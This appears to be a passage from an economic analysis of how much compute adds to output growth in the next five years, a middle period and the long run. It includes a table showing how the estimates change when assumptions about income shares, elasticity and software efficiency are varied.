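In the long run, compute does nearly all essential work, and people, land and other inputs earn 10 percent of income. Hardware no longer improves, so compute grows only as fast as output. If everything else adds 1 percentage point a year to output growth, output and compute both grow 10 percent a year, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10.

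Compute growth, measured in logarithms, falls by a factor of about seven between the first period and the last, but the elasticity rises 45-fold. Compute therefore adds most in the long run, even though it is growing most slowly then. Other reasonable assumptions change how the periods rank.

| Change in assumptions | Next five years | Middle period | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 percent | 4.7 percent | 9.0 percent |
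| People, land and other inputs keep 20 percent of income in the long run | 1.4 percent | 4.7 percent | 4.0 percent |
| The elasticity stays at 0.02 | 1.4 percent | 0.6 percent | Less than 0.1 percent |
| The elasticity is 0.15 from the start | 11.0 percent | 4.7 percent | 9.0 percent |
| Software makes effective compute grow another tenfold a year for five years, then stops improving | 6.2 percent | 4.7 percent | 9.0 percent |

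If other inputs' share of income stays at 20 percent instead of 10, long-run growth halves, and compute adds the most to growth in the middle period. If hardware kept improving by even 8 percent a year in the long run, output would more than double every year by the same calculation, until the time needed to build factories and power plants limited growth.

The order reverses if weak links permanently keep the elasticity at or below 0.02, as the history of computing might suggest. Compute then adds most while firms are still rapidly building more of it, and very little afterwards. Compute also adds most in the next five years if automation is very fast, but in that case because the elasticity is high while compute is still growing rapidly.

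The software row is hard to reconcile with recent data. Software efficiency has been improving quickly for several years, and an extra 5 percentage points of annual growth would be easy to see. One explanation is that much of today's compute goes to experiments and training, which may raise output only later. In that case, growth is only delayed. Another explanation is that a tenfold gain in software efficiency is worth much less to the economy than ten times as many chips. That would lower the forecast for every period in which software is supposed to drive much of the growth.
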